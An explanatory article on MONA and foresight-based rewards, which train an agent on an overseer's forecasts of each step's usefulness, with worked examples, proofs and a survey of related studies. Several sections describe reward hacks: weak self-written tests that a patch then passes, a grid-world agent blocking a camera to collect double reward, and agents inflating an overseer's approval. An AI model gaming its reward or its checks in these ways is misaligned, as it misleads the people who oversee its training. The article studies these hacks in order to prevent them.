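# Foresight-based rewards: training an agent on an overseer's predictions of how useful its actions will prove

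## What it means to reward a step for its expected usefulness

A foresight reward scores one step of a longer task by an overseer's forecast of how much that step will help later. The agent receives it during training, before anyone has seen what the step led to. The overseer can be a person, a group, a trained model, or a prompted language model. Developers usually wait until the task ends instead, then score the result and use that score to decide which earlier steps to encourage. A forecast can replace the result only to the extent that it is accurate, so the method depends almost entirely on who makes the forecasts and how often they are wrong.

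### An agent that acts in steps

Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from scores on its own behaviour. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that can operate a computer. In each step, the agent takes an action in its current situation, and the environment (everything outside the agent) produces a new situation. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The choice is usually partly random, with perhaps a 60% chance of one action and a 40% chance of another. Each step earns a reward, a single number $r$, and training changes the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common.

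Suppose an agent has to repair an invoicing program after a customer complained that it sometimes prints the wrong total. The agent could start by writing a short test that reliably reproduces the error. It could immediately change the line that seems to cause the error, or it could rewrite the whole module that computes totals. More steps follow until the agent hands in its work. The environment gives a reward of 0.2 on the step that first makes the customer's own invoice correct, and a reward of 1 at the end if every invoice is correct.

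Reproducing the fault repairs nothing, and the program is exactly as broken afterwards as it was before. An experienced programmer would often start there all the same, because a fault that appears on demand is much easier to find and a fix for it is much easier to check. So the step earns no reward of its own and is still the best first move. To say that precisely takes a few definitions, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in their standard form. The return from step $t$ onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come:

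$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent counts only the immediate reward, and Murphy calls it myopic.

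Three more quantities follow from the return, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over everything chance could bring:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \pi]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi]$$

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The value $V$ is the total future reward to expect from situation $s$ when policy $\pi$ acts from there on. The action value $Q$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and $\pi$ acts afterwards. The advantage $A$ is the difference: how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average. Some invented numbers for the first step of the repair task, without discounting:

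| First step | How often the policy takes it | Reward at once | Expected later reward | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 20% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.28 |
| Patch at once | 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Rewrite the module | 20% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.22 |

The value of the starting situation is 0.62, the average of the action values weighted by how often the policy takes each action. A myopic agent that considers only the "reward at once" column will patch, although reproducing the fault has by far the highest action value. But each action value depends on an assumption about who acts next. If the agent will ignore the test it has just written, writing the test is worth almost nothing.

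### Three ways to credit an early step

The agent is not given the values in the "expected later reward" column, so they have to come from one of three sources.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. If the agent reproduces a fault, finds the cause, fixes it and earns a reward of 1 at the end, the first step is also credited with that 1. A single episode can be misleading, since a good first step can be followed by a bad patch, and a careless patch can work by luck. Over thousands of episodes the luck averages out, and first steps that tend to lead to success become more frequent, even if nobody understands why they work.

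That last property makes ordinary reinforcement learning powerful, but it also worries the Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. This is harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward captures only part of what people want, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands might be a discovery or a way of cheating the score, and the people in charge may be unable to tell which.

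A second option is to show a judge what followed the step. The judge rates the test after also seeing the diagnosis and the patch that came out of it. Farquhar and colleagues call this hindsight feedback and mention work by Liang and colleagues (2025), who show overseers a simulated outcome of an AI system's action so that flattery earns less reward. The judge has less to guess, but the rating now depends on the outcome, so an agent that can make the outcome look better than it is can raise the rating of every step that led to it.

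The remaining option is to have an overseer predict how useful a step will be. Right after the agent writes its test, the overseer looks at the test and the state of the program, estimates how much closer the test brings the agent to a repair, and gives a score. That score doesn't change if the agent later botches the patch, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the test down for that episode. So the score doesn't depend on how the particular episode happens to turn out, but it does reflect any mistakes the overseer makes. A mistake the overseer makes every time won't average out, even over thousands of episodes.

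### The reward in two parts

Farquhar and colleagues build the predicting option into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. They split the reward for a step into two parts. The instantaneous reward $r^I$ scores what the step achieves at once. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task, which makes it a foresight reward. The agent then learns to choose the action with the highest sum:

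$$\pi(s_t) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\ \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same shape with a different second term:

$$\pi(s_t) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\ \Big[\, r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, \pi(s_j)) \,\Big]$$

The overseer's forecast replaces the sum over later steps that the environment would have supplied. In the table, $r^I$ is the "reward at once" column and $r^A$ is the overseer's guess at the "expected later reward" column. An overseer who guesses both columns correctly for all three openings will steer the agent to reproduce the fault. The agent will still do so if the overseer puts that opening's later reward at 0.7 instead of 0.9, because 0.7 is higher than the 0.6 for patching. If the overseer puts it at 0.5, the agent will patch instead.

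In practice the two parts can be hard to separate. An overseer who reads a step and gives it seven out of ten has probably mixed present merit with future promise, and Farquhar and colleagues used one combined number in their experiments with language models. But they require that the approval not depend on observing the consequences of the agent's action, because that would bring back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning.

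Those incentives are why the reward needs forecasts. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that together earn a high reward but would not do so alone. If passing tests counts towards its reward, the repairing agent could write a weak test that checks a single easy invoice, then submit a patch that does little more than pass it. Myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its own step's reward, removes the training incentive for such plans because the test gets no credit for the patch's reward. All far-sightedness then has to come from the overseer, through a forecast included in the reward.

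An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. To repair a fault, for example, it reproduces the fault because the overseer approves of that step, then traces the cause because the overseer approves of that next, and so on until the repair. The overseer can see the point of every step. The agent loses the chance to learn a strategy like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose point the overseer would not see in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues openly accept that loss. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, whose reward hacks people could mostly still catch and correct.

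This protection has limits. Farquhar and colleagues use diagrams of which quantities influence which to prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the situation its action immediately brings about and the two parts of its current reward. One of those parts is the approval itself, so the agent still gains by making a step look more useful than it is. A myopic agent may also stumble into a harmful sequence of steps that each looked fine, even though it has no incentive to seek one out.

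### Where the idea came from

The assumption that a judge's reaction to one step already takes the future into account is older than the worry about reward hacking. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) let people train a Tetris-playing agent with positive and negative signals. The agent fitted a model of the trainer's signals and picked whichever move the model rated highest, ignoring later rewards on the grounds that the trainer had already considered the long-term effects. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) applied the method to a physical robot. They found this practical because, if the signal is a full judgement of the behaviour, the agent never has to work out which of its past actions deserves credit for a distant result.

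Paul Christiano turned the same structure into a safety proposal in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He imagined an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate actions by the consequences he expects from them. Christiano recognized that in chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which are not always the good ones. He hoped to reduce this problem by giving Hugh plenty of time and help, and even let Hugh use hindsight, which MONA forbids.

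Christiano also gave an example of why the size of a rating matters. Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh can prevent this by rating a fatal crossing far lower than a needless detour, or by approving only of what was sensible given what Arthur knew. A useful forecast therefore has to reflect how much is at stake as well as which action will probably turn out best.

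Process supervision, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues studied further in 2023, brought scores for separate steps to language models. The overseer marks each step of a solution, often without considering where it leads. Farquhar and colleagues object that step scores alone don't prevent reward hacking if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns a process that both looks good at each step and sets up a high score at the end.

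They tested this on a task close to the repair example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was scored on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. It then wrote the program and was scored on passing its own tests. The researchers trained it both ways with identical rewards and changed only whether the second score was also used to train the first step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured score was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on a set of good tests it had never seen. This is a clean comparison of the two training rules on a deliberately small problem with two-step episodes. The researchers had also instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

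MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, does not specify who should forecast a step's usefulness. People can do it, alone or in teams, and can take their time if they do the work before training. A model can learn to do it from past data, such as earlier human ratings. Or the developer can simply ask a language model to assess a step, as the researchers did in the programming task, where the overseer that scored the agent's tests was another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

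## How a forecast becomes a reward and improves the agent

MONA needs only a small change to an ordinary training program. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent play whole episodes as usual. They then split each episode into one-step episodes, add the overseer's forecast to the reward for each step, and train on these with a standard learning algorithm. Because each new episode ends after one step, the algorithm doesn't credit an action with rewards from later steps.

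### The training loop

Take a simpler version of the invoicing repair, in which the environment gives a reward of 1 at the end if every invoice is correct and nothing before that. The value of an action is then just the probability that the repair eventually succeeds. Training on the first step goes like this:

1. The agent looks at the broken program and picks an action from its current policy. Say it reproduces the fault.
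2. The overseer looks at the same program and the action, and forecasts a 0.70 chance of an eventual repair.
3. The training program adds the forecast to the instantaneous reward, which is 0 here, for a score of 0.70.
4. The learning algorithm compares 0.70 with the agent's average score in that situation. It makes the action more likely if the score is above average and less likely if it is below.

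The agent meanwhile carries on with the task, and each later step gets its own forecast and its own update. Policy-gradient methods, the family that Farquhar and colleagues used for their language models, carry out the fourth step with a formula like this one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t) - b(s_t)\,\big]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, such as neural network weights, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The baseline $b$ is the average score in that situation, and the last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Suppose the agent reproduces the fault 20% of the time, patches 60% of the time and rewrites the module 20% of the time, and the overseer's forecasts are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.55. The baseline is 0.55. Reproducing the fault scores 0.15 above it and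 becomes more common, while patching scores 0.05 below it and becomes less common.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the same formula with the return $G_t$ in place of $r^I + r^A$, in which case a botched later step counts against a good first one.

The overseer can score the agent's actions after an episode has ended, as long as its scores don't draw on the outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues collect the episodes first and then add the forecasts.

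### Why the agent can outperform the policy behind the forecast

Now suppose the forecasts are exactly right for some policy $\mu$. The simplest case is an overseer who asks, "How well would this go if I took over after this step?" and always knows the answer. Then $\mu$ is the overseer's own way of working, and the forecast is the value of the next situation $s'$ under $\mu$:

$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V_\mu(s') \mid s,a]$$

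(Farquhar and colleagues leave out the discount factor, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 1$.) Adding the instantaneous reward gives exactly the action value under $\mu$, so a fully trained agent chooses

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a\,\big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big] = \operatorname{argmax}_a\, Q_\mu(s,a)$$

This is one step of policy improvement, a standard operation in reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues use it to prove that the agent's value is at least that of $\mu$ in every situation. The proof starts from the fact that the value of $\mu$ is an average of its action values, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

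$$V_\mu(s) \;\le\; \max_a Q_\mu(s,a) \;=\; Q_\mu(s,\pi(s))$$

The right-hand side is the value of letting the agent take one step and then handing the task to $\mu$. The same inequality holds in the next situation, and in the one after that, so it can be applied again and again, with the agent choosing every action before the handover:

$$V_\mu(s) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + \gamma V_\mu(s_{t+1})\,] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V_\mu(s_{t+2})\,] \le \cdots \le V_\pi(s)$$

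Each inequality moves the handover to $\mu$ one step later without lowering the expected return. Once the handover reaches the end of the episode, $\mu$ never takes over, and the expected return is the agent's own value.

If $\mu$ is an optimal policy, the agent is optimal too, because it does at least as well as $\mu$ and no policy can do better. Farquhar and colleagues call this an existence proof that, with good enough forecasts, MONA can find the best policy for any task.

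"Best" here means earning the most reward from the environment, whether or not that reward captures what people want. If passing a weak test earns reward, the optimal policy may well be to write a weak test and pass it, and forecasts based on that policy would train the agent to do the same. So the theorem shows that a MONA agent can be competent, but its safety has to come from an overseer whose forecasts don't reward the hack.

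In the repair task, suppose the overseer would reproduce the fault half the time, with a 0.70 chance of success, and patch at once half the time, with a 0.50 chance. The overseer's value is

$$V_\mu = 0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.60$$

The agent trained on these forecasts always reproduces the fault, so it succeeds with probability at least 0.70. It may do better, because 0.70 is the overseer's chance of finishing the job after that step. Suppose that once the fault is reproduced, the overseer traces the cause half the time, with a 0.80 chance of success, and guesses at a fix the other half, with a 0.60 chance. The agent has also trained on forecasts for this second step, so it always traces the cause and succeeds with probability 0.80.

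### Between imitation and full optimisation

A perfect imitator of this overseer would reproduce the fault half the time, patch the other half, and succeed with probability 0.60. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement over the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement. MONA's extra success comes from using the overseer's judgement of every option, whereas imitation uses only the overseer's choices.

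For the agent to add anything, the overseer must judge actions better than it chooses them. An overseer that forecast its own success exactly and always took the highest-rated action would already be optimal. But people often judge better than they act. They get tired or hurried, and they may recognize a good move they would not have thought of. A fast agent can apply the overseer's better judgement at every step.

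Ross and Bagnell (2014) described a similar idea for imitation learning a decade before MONA. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* gives the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. A learner trained only to agree with an expert driver may learn to drive off the edge, because the expert would then steer straight ahead and be easy to copy. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, lets the learner drive until a random moment, tries out an action, then hands control to the expert and records the expert's total cost from there. The learner trains to choose actions that lead to low expert costs, so it learns that going over the cliff is far worse than a small disagreement about steering. However, AggreVaTe can measure these costs by letting the expert finish the drive, which would break MONA's rule against using observed consequences.

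One step of improvement still falls short of full optimisation. Suppose that after rewriting the module, the overseer would check the new totals against old invoices half the time (0.90) and hand in the work unchecked half the time (0.20), for an average of 0.55. The trained agent always checks, so a rewrite in its hands would succeed with probability 0.90:

| First step | How often the overseer would take it | Success if the overseer continues | Success if the trained agent continues |
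|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Patch at once | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite the module | 0% | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The agent trains on the column where the overseer continues, so it keeps reproducing the fault and gets only 0.80. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find the better plan, because it rewards the first step based on what the agent itself goes on to achieve.

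The same shortfall blocks some reward hacks. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world that Farquhar and colleagues built, the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both in and collect two rewards. The researchers computed the forecasts from a policy that pushes in only one box. Under that policy, blocking the camera only delays the single delivery, so it adds nothing to the forecast reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the stored results released with the original code. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up hacking 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA on exact forecasts never hacked and pushed in a single box 99.9% of the time.

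With a horizon between one step and the full episode, the agent also counts the real rewards of the next few steps. A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more room for hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which it lowers the reward. An agent that counts only the next reward earns 91 in total, the maximum, while an agent that counts the next two earns −91. The short-sighted agent does better only because the path with the better first reward happens to have the better ending. This example is one reason they could not prove a simple rule linking horizon to performance or safety.

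The gain from a single step of improvement depends heavily on the starting policy. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) tested this on agents that learn from fixed records of past behaviour. One step of improvement over the recorded behaviour usually beat the best published methods that improve repeatedly. The clear exception was data from random behaviour, where repeated improvement did better. This is fairly encouraging for a competent overseer, whose forecasts start from sensible behaviour, though the agents in these tests estimated values from recorded outcomes, not from forecasts.

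*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains mathematically why the first step can gain so much. Choosing the best action by looking one step ahead and then consulting a value estimate amounts to one step of Newton's method, a way of solving equations that often makes large corrections early. The equation being solved is Bellman's, in which the optimal value of a situation equals the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation.

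### What the proof assumes

The proof needs exact forecasts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds when the estimate is the true value of some policy, but not for an arbitrary estimate. Ignoring rewriting, if the overseer underrates reproducing the fault at 0.45 but correctly rates patching at 0.50, the agent patches every time and succeeds with probability 0.50. That is worse than the overseer's own 0.60 and plain imitation. The size of the error the method can tolerate depends on the gaps in value between actions and on the length of the task.

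All the forecasts must also describe the same fixed $\mu$. An overseer might rate reproducing the fault by imagining a hurried colleague finishing the job, and rate patching by imagining a careful one. Both ratings could be correct and still mislead the agent, because the difference between them would depend on the colleagues as well as the actions. The same problem arises if an overseer's assumptions about the colleague gradually change during training.

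The inequality must hold in every situation the agent reaches, including ones $\mu$ would rarely enter. The overseer in the example never rewrites the module, so a record of its own repairs would contain no examples of what to do after a rewrite. MONA's loop helps because the overseer scores steps from the agent's own episodes. For the same reason, Ross and Bagnell collect their costs in situations the learner visits. But the agent must still try the good actions often enough to learn their scores, and forecasts prepared in advance may not cover the situations a changed agent reaches.

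Finally, the proof assumes that the agent chooses the best-scored action everywhere. Ross and Bagnell show how badly this can fail. An expert driver can take a short, narrow road between two cliffs or a longer, safe one. The expert's costs favour the narrow road, so the learner heads for it. If no policy the learner can represent is able to stay on that road, the learner eventually falls off, even though it could have driven the safe one. In their analysis, after enough training the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is how far the best available policy falls short, per step, of always picking the action with the lowest expert cost, a shortfall that is large on the narrow road.

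Heath also replaced the exact forecasts in Camera Dropbox with trained models that predicted intended and hacked behaviour. The best run still showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is not strong evidence that forecast quality matters, because the run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the failure mainly to insufficient training, and the result can't show how well the same forecasts would have worked with full training.

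### Improving the agent again with new forecasts

After one round of training, the overseer can make new forecasts that assume the improved agent will finish the task. For the repair task, these are in the last column of the table: 0.80 for reproducing the fault, 0.50 for patching and 0.90 for rewriting. A second round of training makes the agent rewrite the module and check the totals, and its success rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

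Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. With exact forecasts, each round gives a strictly better policy until it reaches an optimal one. A task with finitely many situations and actions has finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each situation, so the process must end. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes learning from an expert as an approximate step of policy iteration and allows the expert to be any policy, even the agent's initial one. Training could therefore start with forecasts for the untrained agent, although a poor starting policy would probably need more rounds of improvement.

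AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, follows the same loop. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, its neural network does the approximate evaluation and a search through possible moves does the improvement. When forecasts are approximate, a later round can make the agent worse, because the agent may learn to act on a new error in them. Ross and Bagnell prove that policy iteration can be kept stable with learning algorithms that do nearly as well, on average over all rounds, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. One simple way to do this is to train on the data from all rounds so far instead of only the latest.

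Accurate new forecasts also bring MONA back towards ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer always knows the value of the agent's current policy $\pi$, the score for a step becomes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on $G_t$ from one episode, while the overseer supplies the average of $G_t$ over all possible episodes. Both methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, and the forecasts only remove some noise. The multi-step reward hack can also return. If the agent has learned to write patches that do only enough to pass its own tests, an accurate forecast of its reward will be high for a weak test, and training on that forecast will teach the agent to write weak tests.

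Farquhar and colleagues place this case at the far end of a range of ways to construct approval. An overseer who plays every episode to its end in the real environment and calculates the score from the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning, with no safety benefit. An overseer can instead update a forecast by reasoning about what the agent has learned. For example, it can raise its rating of a rewrite because it knows the agent now checks old invoices, which credits the agent with a skill the overseer understands. If the overseer only records which steps tend to come before high rewards, it will also give credit to weak tests.

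## Whose later actions the forecast should assume

A forecast of a step's usefulness is undefined until the overseer has settled who acts next. Take some new numbers for the invoicing repair, this time with an overseer who is poor at finishing a rewrite. Each entry is the chance of an eventual repair:

| First step | If the overseer finishes | If the present agent finishes | If a flawless agent finishes |
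|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Patch at once | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

All three columns can be perfectly accurate even though each ranks a different step highest. The overseer does best after reproducing the fault. The present agent tends to ignore the test it has just written, so it does best by patching immediately. A flawless agent would do best by replacing the whole module.

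A forecast's continuation policy is the policy it assumes will act after the step. This policy is written $\mu$ in the proof that MONA improves on the policy behind the forecasts. The proof holds for any $\mu$, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

Entries like these can be measured, at least when one language model takes over from another. *Handoff Curves* (2026) defines $q_{a \to b}(x,k)$ as the success rate on task $x$ when model $a$ takes the first $k$ steps and model $b$ takes the rest. The overseer's column is this quantity with the agent as $a$, the overseer as $b$ and $k=1$. The researchers ran each combination twice from start to finish, so a measured entry can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a reliable figure needs many tasks. Results also depend on when the handoff happens, so *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compares switches at several points, up to the median number of steps that the first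 model takes on tasks of similar difficulty.

### The overseer's plan or the agent's

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, shown in the first column of the table, the overseer imagines completing the task from the new situation and approves of the action if it would help with that plan. This method permits any step the overseer could use and forbids steps that are useful only with skills the overseer lacks. Rewriting the module gets 0.30 no matter how good the agent has become at rewrites. A weak test that checks one easy invoice also scores badly, because it would be of little use to an overseer who means to repair the program properly.

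The drawback is that the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, since evaluating a plan is easier than devising it and carrying it out. In their next construction, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, but doesn't see what the agent does next. An overseer who couldn't finish a rewrite may now approve of starting one if they understand why this agent could finish it. The agent still gets no credit for a benefit that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues expect this construction to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments with language models.

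"If the agent carries on" could mean the agent as it is today, which is how human trainers often judge a learner, or the agent as it will be after more training. The overseer also has to decide what counts as useful. If the agent tends to exploit its own weak tests, an overseer who forecasts its reward will rate those tests highly, which can be avoided by forecasting whether every invoice will be correct. An overseer who imagines finishing the job is less likely to favour weak tests, because the agent's bad habits don't enter the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues place actually playing the task out lower on their list, even when the overseer does the acting, because observed outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacks.

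*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on how much an agent loses by taking only steps that a weaker partner could continue. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained to solve competition mathematics problems together with a frozen copy of its untrained self. A coin flip at each word boundary determined which copy wrote next, a checker scored the final answer, and training applied only to the words written by the copy that was learning. Working alone, the trained model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. When each model alternated reasoning steps with the untrained copy, with four attempts allowed per problem, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary one.

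So the restriction did almost no harm here, which is encouraging for forecasts that assume the overseer will finish. But the two partners started out identical, and an overseer may think very differently from the agent. The method also rewards the whole response according to its final answer, so it offers none of MONA's protection. Jiao and colleagues had to guard against a new reward hack, too. If control had switched at the ends of sentences, the learning model could have kept it by never ending a sentence, so they switched at words instead.

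*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the claim that judging is easier than doing. The study used JEV, a commercial model that outputs choices and scores instead of text, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts by typing commands. JEV completed 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 82.9% when trained partly on JEV's scores for each action, and 72.8% when trained on outcomes alone.

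However, JEV gave those scores after seeing the whole episode, which MONA rules out. Its judgement in advance was much worse. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object that still needed cleaning, heating or cooling. On average, JEV put 63.8% of its probability on setting the object down as it was, and 14.6% on actions towards the missing step. If JEV accurately forecast its own chance of finishing these tasks, the forecast would often be low even after a good step.

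### When the assumed successor is too capable

A forecast can miss the agent's real prospects in two ways, and Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate them with a simple identity. Let $\hat q$ be the forecast chance of success after a step, $q_\mu$ the true chance if the assumed policy continues, and $q_\pi$ the true chance if the actual agent does:

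$$\hat q - q_\pi = (\hat q - q_\mu) + (q_\mu - q_\pi)$$

The first bracket is ordinary forecasting error. The second is the error from assuming the wrong agent will take the later actions, and predicting that agent's results more accurately won't reduce it. For example, a forecast of 0.95 for rewriting the module is exactly right if a flawless agent takes the later actions, but 0.75 too high if the present agent does.

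Assuming that a flawless agent takes the later actions raises the forecast for patching by 0.15, for reproducing the fault by 0.50 and for rewriting by 0.75. Training compares each score with the average, so equal increases would have changed nothing. These increases are largest for the steps that leave the most difficult work for later, which are the steps a weak agent is least able to follow up.

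Process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution, have this problem in practice. Developers often train them by having a language model finish partial solutions many times and recording how often it succeeds. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that leading process reward models tended to overestimate the chance of success, most of all when a weaker model had to finish and when the problems were hard and unfamiliar. They point out that this isn't very surprising, because the scorer isn't told which model will continue.

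Qiao and colleagues tested the second bracket more directly. On familiar problems, their scorer's errors centred on zero when the policy used to produce its training labels also completed the partial solutions. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters completed each partial solution 16 times instead, the forecasts were too high. The bias was larger on unfamiliar problems, but ordinary error contributes more to it there, so the familiar problems give clearer evidence.

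Park and colleagues address the overestimate by having the model that will take the later steps finish a set of partial solutions. They then retrain the scorer's last layer on that model's success rates. The scorer also learns to give a cautious lower estimate. Qiao and colleagues combine several scorers and give more weight to the lower scores. Their method reduces the overestimate, but it lowers a forecast most where the scorers disagree, which may not be where the agent is weakest.

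None of this makes an ambitious continuation wrong in every case, because MONA trains the later steps too. Suppose that training closes a fraction $f$ of the gap between the present agent and the flawless one, equally after all three openings. The chances of success become:

$$\text{reproduce: } 0.40 + 0.50f \qquad \text{patch: } 0.45 + 0.15f \qquad \text{rewrite: } 0.20 + 0.75f$$

Forecasts that assume a flawless successor lead the agent to rewrite. If the agent doesn't improve later, it then succeeds only 20% of the time, the worst of the three results. If training closes half the gap, rewriting succeeds 57.5% of the time and reproducing the fault succeeds 65% of the time. Rewriting becomes the best opening only when training closes more than 80% of the gap ($f > 0.8$). An overseer who expects a large improvement, but one below that threshold, should still recommend reproducing the fault.

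Closing the gap completely requires good forecasts at every step, an agent that tries the right actions often enough to learn from them, and an agent capable of the skill. Ross and Bagnell's learner headed for a narrow cliff road it could never stay on, and more accurate forecasts of how well a capable driver would do there would not have helped it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if all these conditions hold and the forecasts assume an optimal successor, the agent itself becomes optimal.

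*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a near-flawless source of this kind, a program that can already solve the task. The agent proposes several actions in each situation it visits, and the solver scores them all. If following the solver's scores leads the agent into a difficult situation, the solver therefore scores its actions there too. The method needs a reliable solver, and most tasks for which people would want an overseer's judgement don't have one.

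The overseer can also assume a successor that improves along with the agent. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, did this in ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter language model. In each round, the current agent played many episodes, a scorer learned to predict the average return after each action, and the agent trained on the scores. Success on new tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Choudhury also penalised the agent for moving far from the previous round's policy, because the scores predicted returns under that policy. But these forecasts are learned from the real outcomes of the agent's own behaviour, so the method lacks MONA's protection.

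### Which continuation separates good steps from bad

An accurate forecast can still teach the agent very little if it is nearly the same for every step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied this problem in mathematics. They rewarded a language model for reaching the right answer and added a bonus for each step: the step's advantage under another policy, which they call the prover. The bonus is how much the step changes the prover's chance of finishing correctly. A model that predicts it is a process advantage verifier. With $\pi$ for the agent, $\mu$ for the prover and $\alpha$ for the weight of the bonus, a step's effective reward is

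$$Q_\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A_\mu(s,a)$$

The obvious choice of prover is the agent itself, but then the bonus adds nothing:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A_\pi(s,a) = (1+\alpha)\,Q_\pi(s,a) - \alpha\,V_\pi(s)$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the same for every action in a situation, so it has no effect on which actions become more likely. What remains is the outcome reward, multiplied by a constant. (A MONA agent has no outcome reward from later steps, so forecasts that assume its own continuation would still tell it something new.)

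A very weak prover doesn't help either, because it fails after almost any step, so the advantages are close to zero. They are also close to zero for a very strong prover, which succeeds after almost any step. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a solution begins by restating the question, which leaves a strong prover's chance of success as high as before. When they used the prover's whole chance of success as the bonus instead of the change in it, the agents learned to start every answer with "rephrase the problem" and never found better solutions.

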